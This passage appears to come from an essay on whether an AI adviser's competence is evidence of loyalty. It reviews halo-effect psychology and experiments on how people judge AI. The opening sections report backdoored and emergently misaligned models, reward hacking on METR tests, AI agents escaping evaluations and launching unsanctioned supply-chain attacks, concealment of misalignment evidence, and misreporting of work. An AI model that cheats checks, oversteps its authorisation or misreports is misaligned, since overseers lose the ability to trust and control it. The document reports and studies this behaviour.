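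Good conduct seems to spread too. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore a model that had gone bad in this way. So in these models, conduct in one area is some evidence about conduct in another. If the minister catches her system leaving a casualty estimate out of a minor briefing, she has reason to worry about its advice on the border.

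The experiment with GPT-4o doesn't establish a link between skill and conduct, because training on bad code alone wasn't enough to make the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same insecure answers, but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted the code for a computer security class. This copy's code was just as insecure, yet it did not become broadly misaligned. The trait that spread in the original experiment was apparently a willingness to harm users without their knowledge.

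They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. Its misalignment on other subjects then also appeared only with the trigger. An AI strategist like this could have a spotless record until someone supplied the trigger.

### Cheating and the measured record

An AI system can be skilled and still behave badly. The best evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's general-purpose models, mostly on software tasks, rather than from tests of AI strategists.

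In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating:

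| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tests are reliable.

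METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as expected. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same software harness.

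Someone who saw only the completed tasks would have credited Sol with a time horizon at least 24 times as long as the one METR gets by its usual method. Finding an exploit takes skill, so the longer figure reflects some real ability, but it doesn't measure how well the model solves problems within the rules. The minister has the same difficulty with her forty matters. She could recount them, scoring every success that broke a standing order as a failure, but only if somebody had recorded how the system got its results.

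This doesn't show that Sol meant anyone harm. Cheating on a software test is a failure of integrity, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve METR's post, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was overt enough to detect. It says that if future models misbehave much less, it could become *more* concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR already included attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A very skilled system can produce a clean record whatever its aims are, so its clean record is weaker evidence of good intentions than a clumsy system's would be.

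### Four models in five months

The first successor was GPT-6 Astra, which by OpenAI's account was more capable and better behaved. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. Defenders of the inference from skill to good intentions can fairly cite this result.

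The UK's AI Security Institute compared the same two models in simulated cybersecurity scenarios and got the opposite order. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (inserting malicious code into software that others depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did, though it was given a smaller set of tests.

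Some of this rise may reflect greater skill, since the institute can count an attack only if the model is good enough to finish it. Skill can't explain all of it, because Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. Even so, a buyer who had seen only OpenAI's test would have been quite wrong about how Astra behaved in the institute's.

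In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

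Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", meaning that it gave up less often before finishing a task. But it could also carry on without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The same persistence may well have caused both the better results and the worse conduct, since a system that has learned to get past obstacles may treat limits on its authority as obstacles too.

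OpenAI's admission deserves more weight than its praise for its own models. The company gave up a launch when it shelved a model, while calling a model its most aligned required no sacrifice. By the diverging-interest test, the decision to shelve the model is some evidence that OpenAI takes these limits seriously, but it doesn't follow that its models do.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and intends it to be its most capable model for complex professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card quoted by thezvi rates it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This would be a particular problem in a strategist, because a leader's record of her adviser consists partly of the adviser's own reports, and leaving out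 difficulties makes the adviser look better.

### When the inference is sound

A leader can reasonably infer good intentions from good advice if the adviser had to pass checks that a disloyal one would probably have failed, and if the adviser will still have something to lose after she acts on the advice. A chief of staff with a long career behind him usually meets both conditions, though he may not if he is about to retire or an enemy offers him a large bribe.

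The inference from skill to good intentions can also be sound for an adviser that nobody has vetted, if its record includes occasions when it could have gained by breaking a rule or serving someone else. This holds only if somebody has checked how the adviser got its results, because it might have broken the rule and still succeeded.

Inferring good intentions from skill is unsound when the leader has only results to go on, when the adviser can recognise its tests, or when the next decision is worth far more to a disloyal adviser than anything it has handled before. The inference is unsound for the minister on the northern border, because she has only the forty results to go on and doesn't know whether or how the developer tested the system's aims.

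## Why people read good motives into good results

The minister has no sound basis for trusting her system's motives on the northern border, but she will probably trust them anyway. Psychologists have described two habits of judgement that could lead her to do so. One is the halo effect, in which her admiration for the system's skill would raise her opinion of its motives. The other is that people take one brilliant act as proof of skill but a decent act as only slight evidence of good character, because bad people also behave decently when it suits them. If this second habit governs her judgement, her opinion of the system's motives is about the same as when it arrived eighteen months ago.

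Almost all the research on both habits is about how people judge other people, or their own teams or companies. The experiments in which people judge AI systems are newer and form a separate body of evidence.

### Thorndike's aviation cadets

In a 1915 study of ratings in industry, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that supervisors who gave an employee a high score for one quality tended to give him high scores for the others too. He had a better chance to examine the pattern in the US Army, where commanders scored their officers on a standard scale. The scale had separate headings for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and personal qualities. Thorndike called the last of these character, and it covered industry, dependability, loyalty and freedom from conceit and selfishness. A commander who thought an officer clever but doubted his loyalty could therefore score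 him high for intelligence and lower for character.

Thorndike (1920) concluded that commanders made far too few distinctions between one quality and another when they rated their men. One rater scored 137 aviation cadets. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, his scores for intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they rise in perfect step. For the next three raters Thorndike studied, scores for physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even".

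The correlations between the ratings were too high, because a cadet's build is surely not that good a guide to his mind or his morals. They were also too even, because real qualities should go together to very different degrees. One would expect an officer's intelligence to have much more to do with his leadership than with his physique, yet the first rater's correlations were .58 for intelligence and leadership and .51 for intelligence and physique. You would get scores like these if each commander formed one general impression of a man and let it affect every heading on the form.

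The clearest case was flying, a highly specialised skill. Eight raters scored the same men on flying and on general ability as an officer. The two scores correlated .67 on average, but Thorndike thought the true correlation could be about .25 at most.

A simple model gives an idea of how much a general impression would have to contribute to produce this gap. Suppose that each score is the man's true quality plus the rater's general impression of him, and that the impression has nothing to do with either quality. If the impression accounts for a share *s* of the variation in each score, then

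correlation between the scores = *s* + (1 − *s*) × true correlation

If the true correlation is .25, the impression has to account for about 56% of the variation to produce a correlation of .67. Thorndike had no independent measure of how well these men flew or commanded, so the .25 was only his judgement. But even if the true correlation were .5, the impression would still have to account for about a third of the variation.

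The textbook's author thought the average rater would not overcome this bias unless the scale helped him, for instance by making him rate everyone on one quality before starting on the next.

### The Belgian instructor

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that a correlation between two judgements doesn't prove that one influenced the other. People with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. Even if they aren't, differences in taste can create a correlation. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty, brawny men and a drama major who likes witty men with lean, ascetic looks. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, the two raters will favour different men, but both will give their favourites high marks for likability and looks, even though neither judgement has affected the other.

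They therefore ran an experiment, filming two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one he was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he set weekly multiple-choice quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one version, said how much they would like him as a teacher, and then rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent.

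The students who saw the warm version liked him more, by 5.48 to 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more in one film, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both.

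The students didn't notice this effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most said that it hadn't. They asked others the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of those traits. (The cold group could have been partly right if he was unattractive in all these respects, but then the warm group had misjudged him.) Most stuck to their denials under further questioning. One young woman insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". So if an aide asks the minister whether forty good plans have affected her view of the system's loyalty, a sincere "no" is weak evidence that they haven't.

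Nisbett and Wilson distinguish three ways the halo effect might work, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, people use a general impression of someone to fill in qualities they know nothing about. In the second, the impression changes how they read ambiguous behaviour, so that "impetuous" means one thing when it describes a friendly person and another when it describes an angry one. In the strongest, it changes their judgements even of things they can see for themselves, such as a man's face. Nisbett and Wilson believed they had demonstrated this version.

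The minister's case doesn't depend on the strongest version, because she has hardly any direct information about the system's aims and is free to assume what they are. She also sees a lot of ambiguous behaviour. If the system leaves an option out of a briefing, it could be saving her time or hiding something, and after forty good plans she will probably think it was saving her time.

The experiment is limited evidence about a minister. The students had seen the man for about seven minutes and had nothing at stake. They were rating how appealing they found him, and a feeling about an accent probably shifts more easily than a considered judgement about whether someone is working for the enemy. The influence also ran from likability to other qualities, whereas the minister starts from the adviser's skill. Much of the literature starts from likability too. In the experiment reported in *When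 You're Hot, You're Hot!*, for example, people who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than people who had heard he was cold.

### How success colours everything else

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, tested whether people infer other qualities from results. In *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975), he had small groups of students estimate a company's future sales and earnings from its financial records. He then told randomly chosen groups that they had done well and the others that they had done badly, regardless of their estimates. The groups told they had done well described themselves as more cohesive and more motivated, and thought that their members had communicated better. Because the feedback was random, the way the groups had really worked together can't explain the difference.

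Staw was criticizing research that asks members of successful and unsuccessful teams how they work together and then concludes that good communication causes success. The minister's reviews could go wrong in the same way. Suppose she asks her staff, after the fortieth good result, whether the system has been open with them and has taken their objections seriously. If they answer like Staw's students, the good results will partly shape what they say about the system's behavior.

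The students' reasoning was defensible, though. They believed the scores, and a group that communicates well probably does produce better estimates, so a student unsure how well the group had worked together could reasonably treat a good score as some evidence of good communication. The same reasoning is much weaker for an AI strategist's motives, because a disloyal system may have no reason to plan a bad convoy route, whereas bad communication would usually make a group's estimate worse.

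Every year *Fortune* magazine has executives, directors and analysts rate large companies in their own industries on qualities that include the quality of management and responsibility to the community and the environment. Jean McGuire, Alison Sundgren and Thomas Schneeweis reported in 1988 that a company's rating for social responsibility was more closely related to its earlier financial results than to its later ones. Raters may have thought better of a company's conduct because they knew it was making money. But profitable companies also have more money to spend on good works, so the higher ratings may have been accurate.

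In 1994, Brad Brown and Susan Perry tried to remove the halo from company ratings. They predicted each company's rating from its financial record and kept only the part that the record didn't explain. This correction is sensible if profit has nothing to do with responsibility, but if profitable companies really do behave better, it also removes some of the real differences in behavior. We can't tell how much from the ratings and financial records alone.

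### True and illusory halo

Psychologists use "true halo" for the part of the agreement between two ratings that comes from a real connection between the qualities, and "illusory halo" for the part that the rater adds. The two are hard to separate in practice. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained that researchers disagreed about how to define rating errors, and even more about which statistics to use for them.

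People's assumptions about which traits go together can bias their judgments even when the evidence contradicts them. In *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, Berman and Kenny (1976) had people rate others on traits that were correlated to differing degrees. The raters' assumptions distorted their ratings by about the same amount whether the actual correlation was high or low, and whether they gave the ratings immediately or after a delay. If that holds for leaders, a minister who assumes that clever advisers are loyal will overestimate how closely the two traits are linked, whether or not a real link exists.

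The best figures for the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model come from a review of 132 samples of adults in work settings, most of them judging their leaders or co-workers. In 2007 Colquitt, Scott and LePine, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined the correlations between people's ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, and corrected them for the unreliability of the questionnaires:

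| Pair of qualities | Correlation | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and benevolence | .62 | 11 | 2,062 |
| Ability and integrity | .66 | 14 | 3,269 |
| Benevolence and integrity | .68 | 21 | 5,837 |

These correlations are high and strikingly even, like those Thorndike found. Benevolence and integrity both concern a person's intentions, and some theorists treat them as a single quality, so we would expect ratings of the two to correlate much more closely with each other than with ratings of ability. But integrity ratings correlate almost as closely with ability ratings as with benevolence ratings.

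Some of this agreement is probably true halo, since managers, like generals, have usually been screened. But respondents often had much better evidence of a manager's competence than of his benevolence. On one widely used scale, employees rate whether a manager is "known to be successful" at what he tries to do, which they can often observe. They also rate whether he would knowingly do anything to hurt them, though they may never have seen him in a position where hurting them would have helped him.

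Colquitt and colleagues caution that in many of the studies the same person supplied both ratings, which can inflate the correlation between them. They also suspect that the three qualities are easier to distinguish in theory than when filling in a form, or that their definitions overlap. A generally trusting disposition explains little of the correlation between ratings of ability and benevolence. It correlates only .15 with the first and .20 with the second, and controlling for it lowers the correlation between them from .62 to about .61.

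However, people don't merge the three qualities completely. When Colquitt and colleagues considered them together, each was related to trust independently of the other two, with standardised coefficients of .39 for ability, .26 for benevolence and .15 for integrity. The qualities are highly correlated, which makes these coefficients unstable, so their order matters less than the fact that none of them was zero.

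The practical difference between true and illusory halo can be large. Suppose advisers' ability and benevolence both follow bell curves, and the minister's adviser is better than about 98% of the others in ability. If the real correlation between the two were .62, she should expect it to be more benevolent than about 89% of them. If the correlation were .25, the figure Thorndike allowed for flying, she should expect about 69%. If there were no correlation, she should expect 50%, the same as for an adviser of unknown ability. Nobody has measured the real correlation among AI strategists. A minister who relies on her experience of generals and managers is assuming a correlation she saw among people with careers behind them, and part of that correlation was probably illusory.

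### One brilliant plan and one lie

The second habit of judgement concerns what people think a single act can prove. Connelly, Crook and colleagues describe it in *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* (2018), drawing on a theory that Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer set out in 1979. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly but an unskilled person can only perform badly, so they take one excellent performance as proof of skill and may put a poor one down to an off day. With honesty, they assume that a dishonest person can act either way but an honest person doesn't act dishonestly. They therefore take one dishonest act as proof of dishonesty, but an honest act doesn't prove honesty to them, because a dishonest person could have done it too.

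John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found this pattern in experiments published in 1987. People gave more weight to clever acts than to stupid ones when they judged intelligence, and more to dishonest acts than to honest ones when they judged honesty. In a review two years later, the two argued that people give an act more weight the better it distinguishes one kind of person from another. This also explains why extreme acts usually weigh more than moderate ones.

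In this form the idea is close to a likelihood ratio. Some made-up numbers for an adviser show how lopsided the result can be:

| What the leader sees | Chance if the adviser is skilled or honest | Chance if it isn't | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant plan | 10% | 0.5% | multiplies odds of skill by 20 |
| A poor plan | 20% | 40% | halves odds of skill |
| A truthful report | 99% | 80% | multiplies odds of honesty by 1.24 |
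| A lie | 1% | 20% | divides odds of honesty by 20 |

By these numbers, one brilliant plan more than makes up for four poor ones, but it takes about fourteen truthful reports to make up for one lie.

People are right not to infer good motives from a single honest act, or even from forty if a dishonest adviser would wait until the stakes were high before lying, as the enemy does in Sobel's model.

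If an AI adviser's good acts barely change a leader's opinion of its character, then her present opinion is still close to her first one, and she should ask what that was based on. She may have assumed the system was loyal because her own ministry bought it, or because a colleague vouched for the developer. After eighteen months without a visible betrayal, she will mistake that assumption for something she has learned.

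The same asymmetry can preserve distrust. Connelly and colleagues describe relationships between firms as starting from suspicion, with each side expecting the other to take advantage. A minister who began by suspecting a foreign developer could see forty good results and remain just as suspicious, even if the system were loyal, because a clever enemy could have arranged them all. Under this asymmetry, one minister could trust the system and another suspect it after the same forty results, whereas the halo effect would raise both ministers' opinion of its motives.

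### Why one betrayal may not count

People react strongly to a single dishonest act. Connelly and colleagues quote a remark by Peter Kim and colleagues that "embezzling from a company once makes us an embezzler", whether or not we steal again. An embezzler's employer can see that money is missing and that somebody took it, but bad strategic advice usually looks like a mistake, so a disloyal adviser may keep a leader's trust after its first betrayal.

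Suppose the system deliberately recommends a weak deployment, and the minister loses a depot. She has to decide whether the loss is evidence about the system's skill or its motives. If she attributes it to a lack of skill, she will be lenient, because she believes that even excellent planners have bad days. On the numbers above, one poor plan halves the odds that the system is skilled, but after twenty or forty successes those odds are so high that halving them makes no practical difference. She doesn't divide the odds that it is honest by twenty, because she hasn't noticed anything dishonest.

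The halo effect makes people more likely to mistake a betrayal for an error, because a good general impression of an adviser influences how they interpret an ambiguous event. How the adviser explains itself may matter too. In experiments that Kim and colleagues published in 2004, people accused of incompetence regained trust more successfully by apologising, while people accused of dishonesty did so by denying responsibility. An adviser that had betrayed a minister could therefore gain a good deal by apologising for a miscalculation.

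### How the two habits fit together

The halo effect and the asymmetry could each leave a leader trusting a successful adviser, but they should affect her opinion of its loyalty differently. If the halo effect dominates, that opinion should rise as successes accumulate and fall after an honest mistake, such as misreading a fuel table. If the asymmetry dominates, neither successes nor honest mistakes should change it much, and only an evident betrayal should have a large effect.

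The high correlations in Colquitt and colleagues' review fit a halo effect, though they were mostly measured at a single point in time and can't show which opinion came first. But Connelly and colleagues argue that a partner's poor performance gives a firm little reason to suspect ill intent, and that trust in competence and trust in integrity move somewhat independently. In their review of 150 samples, covering 37,366 relationships between organisations, firms that trusted a partner's competence incurred higher costs in negotiating the initial contract, while firms that trusted its integrity incurred lower ones.

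That is some of the better evidence that people can respect a partner's skill without assuming good intentions, since these firms apparently wanted more protection in their contracts with partners they considered capable. But firms have lawyers and a natural occasion to ask what the other side might do to them before they sign anything. The minister may have had a similar occasion when her ministry bought the system, but she has none in the four hours before she must decide about the border.

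The two habits can also follow one another. A leader might start by assuming that her system is loyal, keep assuming so because nothing contradicts it, and then grow more certain as the system's successes improve her general opinion of it. Each step would feel cautious to her, because she would only be declining to suspect an adviser that had done nothing wrong.

### When the abler party looks colder

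One line of research seems to contradict the halo effect directly. In *Fundamental Dimensions of Social Judgment*, Charles Judd and colleagues (2005) told people about two unfamiliar groups, one of which behaved more competently than the other, and gave ambiguous information about how warm each group was. Warmth, meaning perceived friendliness and good intent, is the measure in social psychology closest to benevolence. With a halo effect, people would have judged the more competent group to be warmer too, but they judged it to be colder. Psychologists call this the compensation effect, because an advantage on one quality seems to be offset by a disadvantage on the other.

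The effect also appears with real groups. Vincent Yzerbyt and colleagues found that French and Belgian respondents both saw the French as more competent and the Belgians as warmer. Later work by the same researchers suggests that compensation is specific to warmth and competence. When they varied another desirable quality, they found the usual halo effect.

Compensation depends on comparison, and this is the most important point for the minister. When Judd and colleagues had people judge only one party, its competence raised their opinion of its warmth, as the halo effect predicts. A plausible reason is that people comparing two parties try to be fair to both, so they credit the less able one with another good quality to make up for its disadvantage, a concern that doesn't arise when they judge only one.

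A leader with one AI strategist is much closer to the second condition. She sees one system's recommendations and results, with no rival whose plans were a little worse but who might seem friendlier. So the halo effect is the better guide to how she will judge its motives. But these experiments mostly used short descriptions of strangers, and participants did not have to live with the consequences. The results support this prediction but don't come close to proving it for a minister who has worked with a system for eighteen months.

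The minister may start to compare the system with her own generals. If its plans keep beating theirs, she may come to see it as brilliant but cold, and them as slower but devoted. Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske reported in 2012 that something similar can happen without a comparison. When a speaker praises only a person's competence and warmth would also be relevant, listeners tend to notice the omission and infer that the person is not very nice. A briefing officer who talks at length about the system's accuracy and doesn't mention whose side it is on might therefore unintentionally help the minister by making her more cautious about its motives.

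However, comparing advisers doesn't make her a better judge of their loyalty. She might buy a second AI strategist and find that the first gets 90% of its forecasts right and the second 75%. If people judge machines as they judged Judd's groups, she will tend to see the second as better-intentioned and may prefer its advice on the border. But the first system's greater accuracy is no reason to suspect its motives, just as its forty good plans were no reason to trust them. She could end up taking worse advice from a system whose aims she knows just as little about.

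## Experiments on how people judge AI systems

A leader may well judge an AI strategist built on a language model as she would judge a chief of staff, because it gives its advice in sentences and can argue for it. She could instead treat it like a pocket calculator, as equipment that works or doesn't, without taking its accuracy as a sign of good character.

Researchers have tested how people judge chatbots, imaginary managers and robots. The participants were mostly students or people paid to take part online, with little at stake, and none judged an AI strategist. On balance, people seem to think somewhat better of an AI system's intentions when they think it is capable, but they still rate its intentions below its ability.

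### Abler chatbots seem friendlier

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, recruited 115 people, most around 20 years old, to chat with Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of competence and of warmth. Each of these participants discussed a single topic, such as biology or relationship advice, with all nine combinations, in two exchanges per combination, and then rated each combination on seven-point scales.

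The table shows how far the average rating moved when the researchers raised one quality from its minimal level.

| Rating | Competence raised to medium | Competence raised to maximal | Warmth raised to medium | Warmth raised to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How competent | +2.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| How warm | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| How far they trust it | +2.0 | +2.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
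| How human-like | no reliable change | no reliable change | +1.0 | +1.3 |

Participants rated moderately competent chatbots 1.1 points warmer than minimally competent ones, nearly two-thirds of the increase produced by telling the model to be moderately warm. Making chatbots warmer raised their competence ratings much less. Participants did not see the more competent chatbots as more human, which suggests that a leader who insists her system is only a machine could still infer warmth from its competence.

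The participants also had nine versions to compare. In Judd's experiments, comparing two groups of people made the abler group seem colder. That did not happen here, perhaps because participants rated the versions one at a time.

Warmth ratings stopped rising once competence reached the medium level. Raising competence from medium to maximal lowered them by about a quarter of a point, a change small enough to be chance. Part of the reason warmth didn't rise is that participants barely noticed the difference, since their ratings of competence rose by only half a point. But at the earlier rate, even that half point should have added about 0.2 of a point of warmth. People seem to find an inept chatbot cold, but not to find a highly competent one warmer than an adequate one. If the minister judges her system like this, she formed her good opinion of it after the first few sound plans, and the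 rest of the forty have not changed it much.

Some of the effect may not be a mistake. Someone who asks for relationship advice and gets a vague, useless reply may fairly feel that the chatbot isn't trying to help, and a model told to be incompetent may really write colder sentences. Nisbett and Wilson could check for such differences by playing their films without sound. Kadambi and colleagues checked their chatbots by asking the participants, so they can't tell whether a chatbot was warmer or only seemed warmer.

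Perceived warmth also differs from benevolence. Participants answered the question "How warm was the AI?", with "friendly" as an example of what "warm" meant. Friendliness is a way of behaving that fraudsters selling annuities rely on, while Garbo kept his German controllers' trust even when he scolded them. Participants also rated the chatbots more than half a point warmer when the conversation was about relationships or healthy living than when it was about history or biology, though a chatbot's aims don't depend on the topic.

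Participants also answered a question closer to the minister's concern, rating how far the chatbot could take their perspective or understand their intent. Competence raised this rating by about a point. It is sensible to infer understanding from good answers. But the fraudster also understands his customers' aims, so good answers don't show that an AI adviser shares a leader's aims.

Competence affected trust ratings about four times as much as warmth did. When these participants said they trusted a chatbot, they seem mostly to have meant that it was good at answering. A single question about "trust" is therefore a poor measure of what people think of a system's motives.

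### Asking about benevolence directly

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a page with a small AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants the assistant gave only a summary of the post, while for others it added topic tags and a fact-check. About half the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. Participants then filled in a questionnaire based on the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model, rating how much they agreed with statements such as "This AI assistant is honest" and "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind".

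On a seven-point scale (midpoint 4), participants gave the assistant average scores of 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. So they thought it capable but, on average, had hardly any opinion about whether it was on their side, which is reasonable given that they had seen the panel once.

Participants who thought the assistant more intelligent also thought better of its intentions. Mao and colleagues estimated the strength of the link between perceived intelligence and each quality at .65 for ability, .49 for integrity and .36 for benevolence, where 0 means no link, holding constant how far participants saw the assistant as a person. If one participant rated the assistant's intelligence a standard deviation higher than another did, we should expect them to rate its benevolence about a third of a standard deviation higher, or roughly half a point.

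Holding constant how much the assistant seemed like a person probably understates the link between perceived intelligence and benevolence. Participants who thought the assistant intelligent also tended to see it as more like a person, and those who saw it that way rated its benevolence higher. Based on the model's figures, including this indirect route brings the total link to about .50 for benevolence, close to the .52 for integrity but still below the .66 for ability.

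Ratings of ability and integrity were the most closely related of the trust qualities, at .68 on the measure Mao and colleagues used. Colquitt and colleagues found .66 for the same pair, mostly in ratings of leaders and co-workers. The measures aren't identical, but the similar figures suggest that people separate a machine's skill from its honesty about as poorly as they do a manager's.

These links are only correlations. As in many of the studies in that review, the same people gave both ratings, so someone enthusiastic about AI could give high marks on both without inferring good will from intelligence.

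The randomised part of the experiment was too weak to show whether an AI system's skill affects people's opinion of its motives. Participants who saw three functions agreed that the assistant could do more things, but they did not reliably think it more intelligent, and their ratings of its ability, integrity and benevolence were not significantly higher. To test the question, the researchers needed two groups that differed in how able they thought the assistant was, and the extra functions didn't produce that difference. Participants also never saw the assistant succeed at anything. It displayed text that the researchers had prepared in advance, and participants couldn't find out whether following it would have served them well.

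The explanations may have made the AI seem slightly more benevolent, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the effect is real, it should worry the minister slightly, because a disloyal adviser can write an explanation as easily as a loyal one.

### An AI manager that awards a bonus

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI system seemed to have some power over the participants. Teams of three strangers tried to pick out a robber from five similar cartoon characters. Participants believed that an AI manager then chose the best player, who received an extra £0.50, but the choice was random.

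The 1,157 participants in the first experiment read a description of the manager before hearing the result. One version described it as a strong problem-solver that "confidently tackles challenges", and another as cautious, easily overruled and sometimes unable to solve complex problems. People who read the flattering version rated the manager higher for competence, for leadership and as a teammate. They did not reliably rate it as fairer or more trustworthy, the ratings closest to a judgement of its intentions.

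This is only weak evidence against the inference, because the description explained only about 0.6% of the variation in competence ratings, so differences in perceived skill could have had little effect on other ratings. Among the players who missed the bonus, those who had read the flattering version did rate the manager as fairer and more trustworthy. Han and colleagues conclude that a reputation for competence softens bad news. The data support this only weakly, because there was no statistically reliable difference between the description's effects on winners and losers. There were also about twice as many losers, which made a small effect easier to detect among them.

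Winning affected the ratings most. Winners rated the manager higher on everything, and winning explained about 5% of the variation in ratings of its fairness and 6% in ratings of its trustworthiness. These shares are small, but they are several times what the description explained. Similarly, Staw's students thought better of their groups after random praise. A winner might defend his ratings by saying that he had played well and that a manager who noticed must be a good judge, an argument that has some merit if he did play well.

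The minister is more like the winners than like someone reading a description. She knows her system through forty matters that turned out well for her, and she has presumably had some credit for them. A single favourable decision worth fifty pence was enough to make the machine seem fairer to Han and colleagues' players. But the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a skilled system, because the manager showed no skill in choosing the winner.

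Han and colleagues also examined warmth, as a side question, while preparing pictures for their second experiment. They asked 152 people to choose repeatedly between two grainy versions of a face, picking the one that looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman, and then averaged the choices into composite faces. Another 226 people rated the composites. Those meant to look competent were rated as more competent, but not consistently as warmer. The competent-looking male face scored 5.75 for warmth, against 4.73 for the less competent one. The competent-looking neutral face scored about half a point higher than its counterpart, which could be chance with so few raters per face, and the competent-looking female face scored slightly lower than its counterpart.

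This is weak evidence against a halo effect. Two of the three comparisons lean towards such an effect, the faces meant to look less competent were also blurrier, and the raters judged only the look of faces that had not advised or managed anybody. The raters' scores for trustworthiness, fairness and warmth tended to rise and fall together, separately from their scores for dominance and leadership. So people can distinguish good intent from capability in a machine's face, at least roughly, when they have no other information.

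### Able but cold

A more common objection is that people already see AI systems as clever and unfeeling, so they won't assume that the systems mean well. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent studies, by Samson and Zaleskiewicz and by Tu and colleagues, as finding that people commonly see AI teammates as competent but lacking warmth. Mao and colleagues' averages look similar, with ability rated more than a point above benevolence.

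However, a low average rating for warmth is compatible with a halo effect. Suppose that people rate a poor AI system 3 for ability and 3 for warmth, and an excellent one 6 for ability and 4 for warmth. They would describe the excellent system as able but cold, yet they would rate it a point warmer than the poor one purely because it was better at its job. Kadambi and colleagues found a rise of about this size. Feeling that her system is cold would therefore not stop the minister from thinking better of its motives with each success, and it might even reassure her that she was immune.

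People may also see a machine as cold because they are comparing it with the human members of their team, as the compensation effect would predict. They would then be judging the software less friendly than their colleagues, which is different from judging whether it serves their interests. Someone could easily think it cold and impartial, which is a fairly favorable view of an adviser.

An AI teammate's role can also reverse the usual impression. Nixon and colleagues put an AI teammate called Alex Ivy into 17 teams of undergraduates, 48 of whom took part in the study, for weekly problem-solving sessions of about ten minutes. In nine teams it challenged the group whenever they agreed too quickly. In the other eight it encouraged quieter members to speak but could not propose solutions. Students used somewhat more social language towards the supportive version (a difference just short of statistical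 significance) and called it a teammate more often, but rated it less helpful in every session. Some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader".

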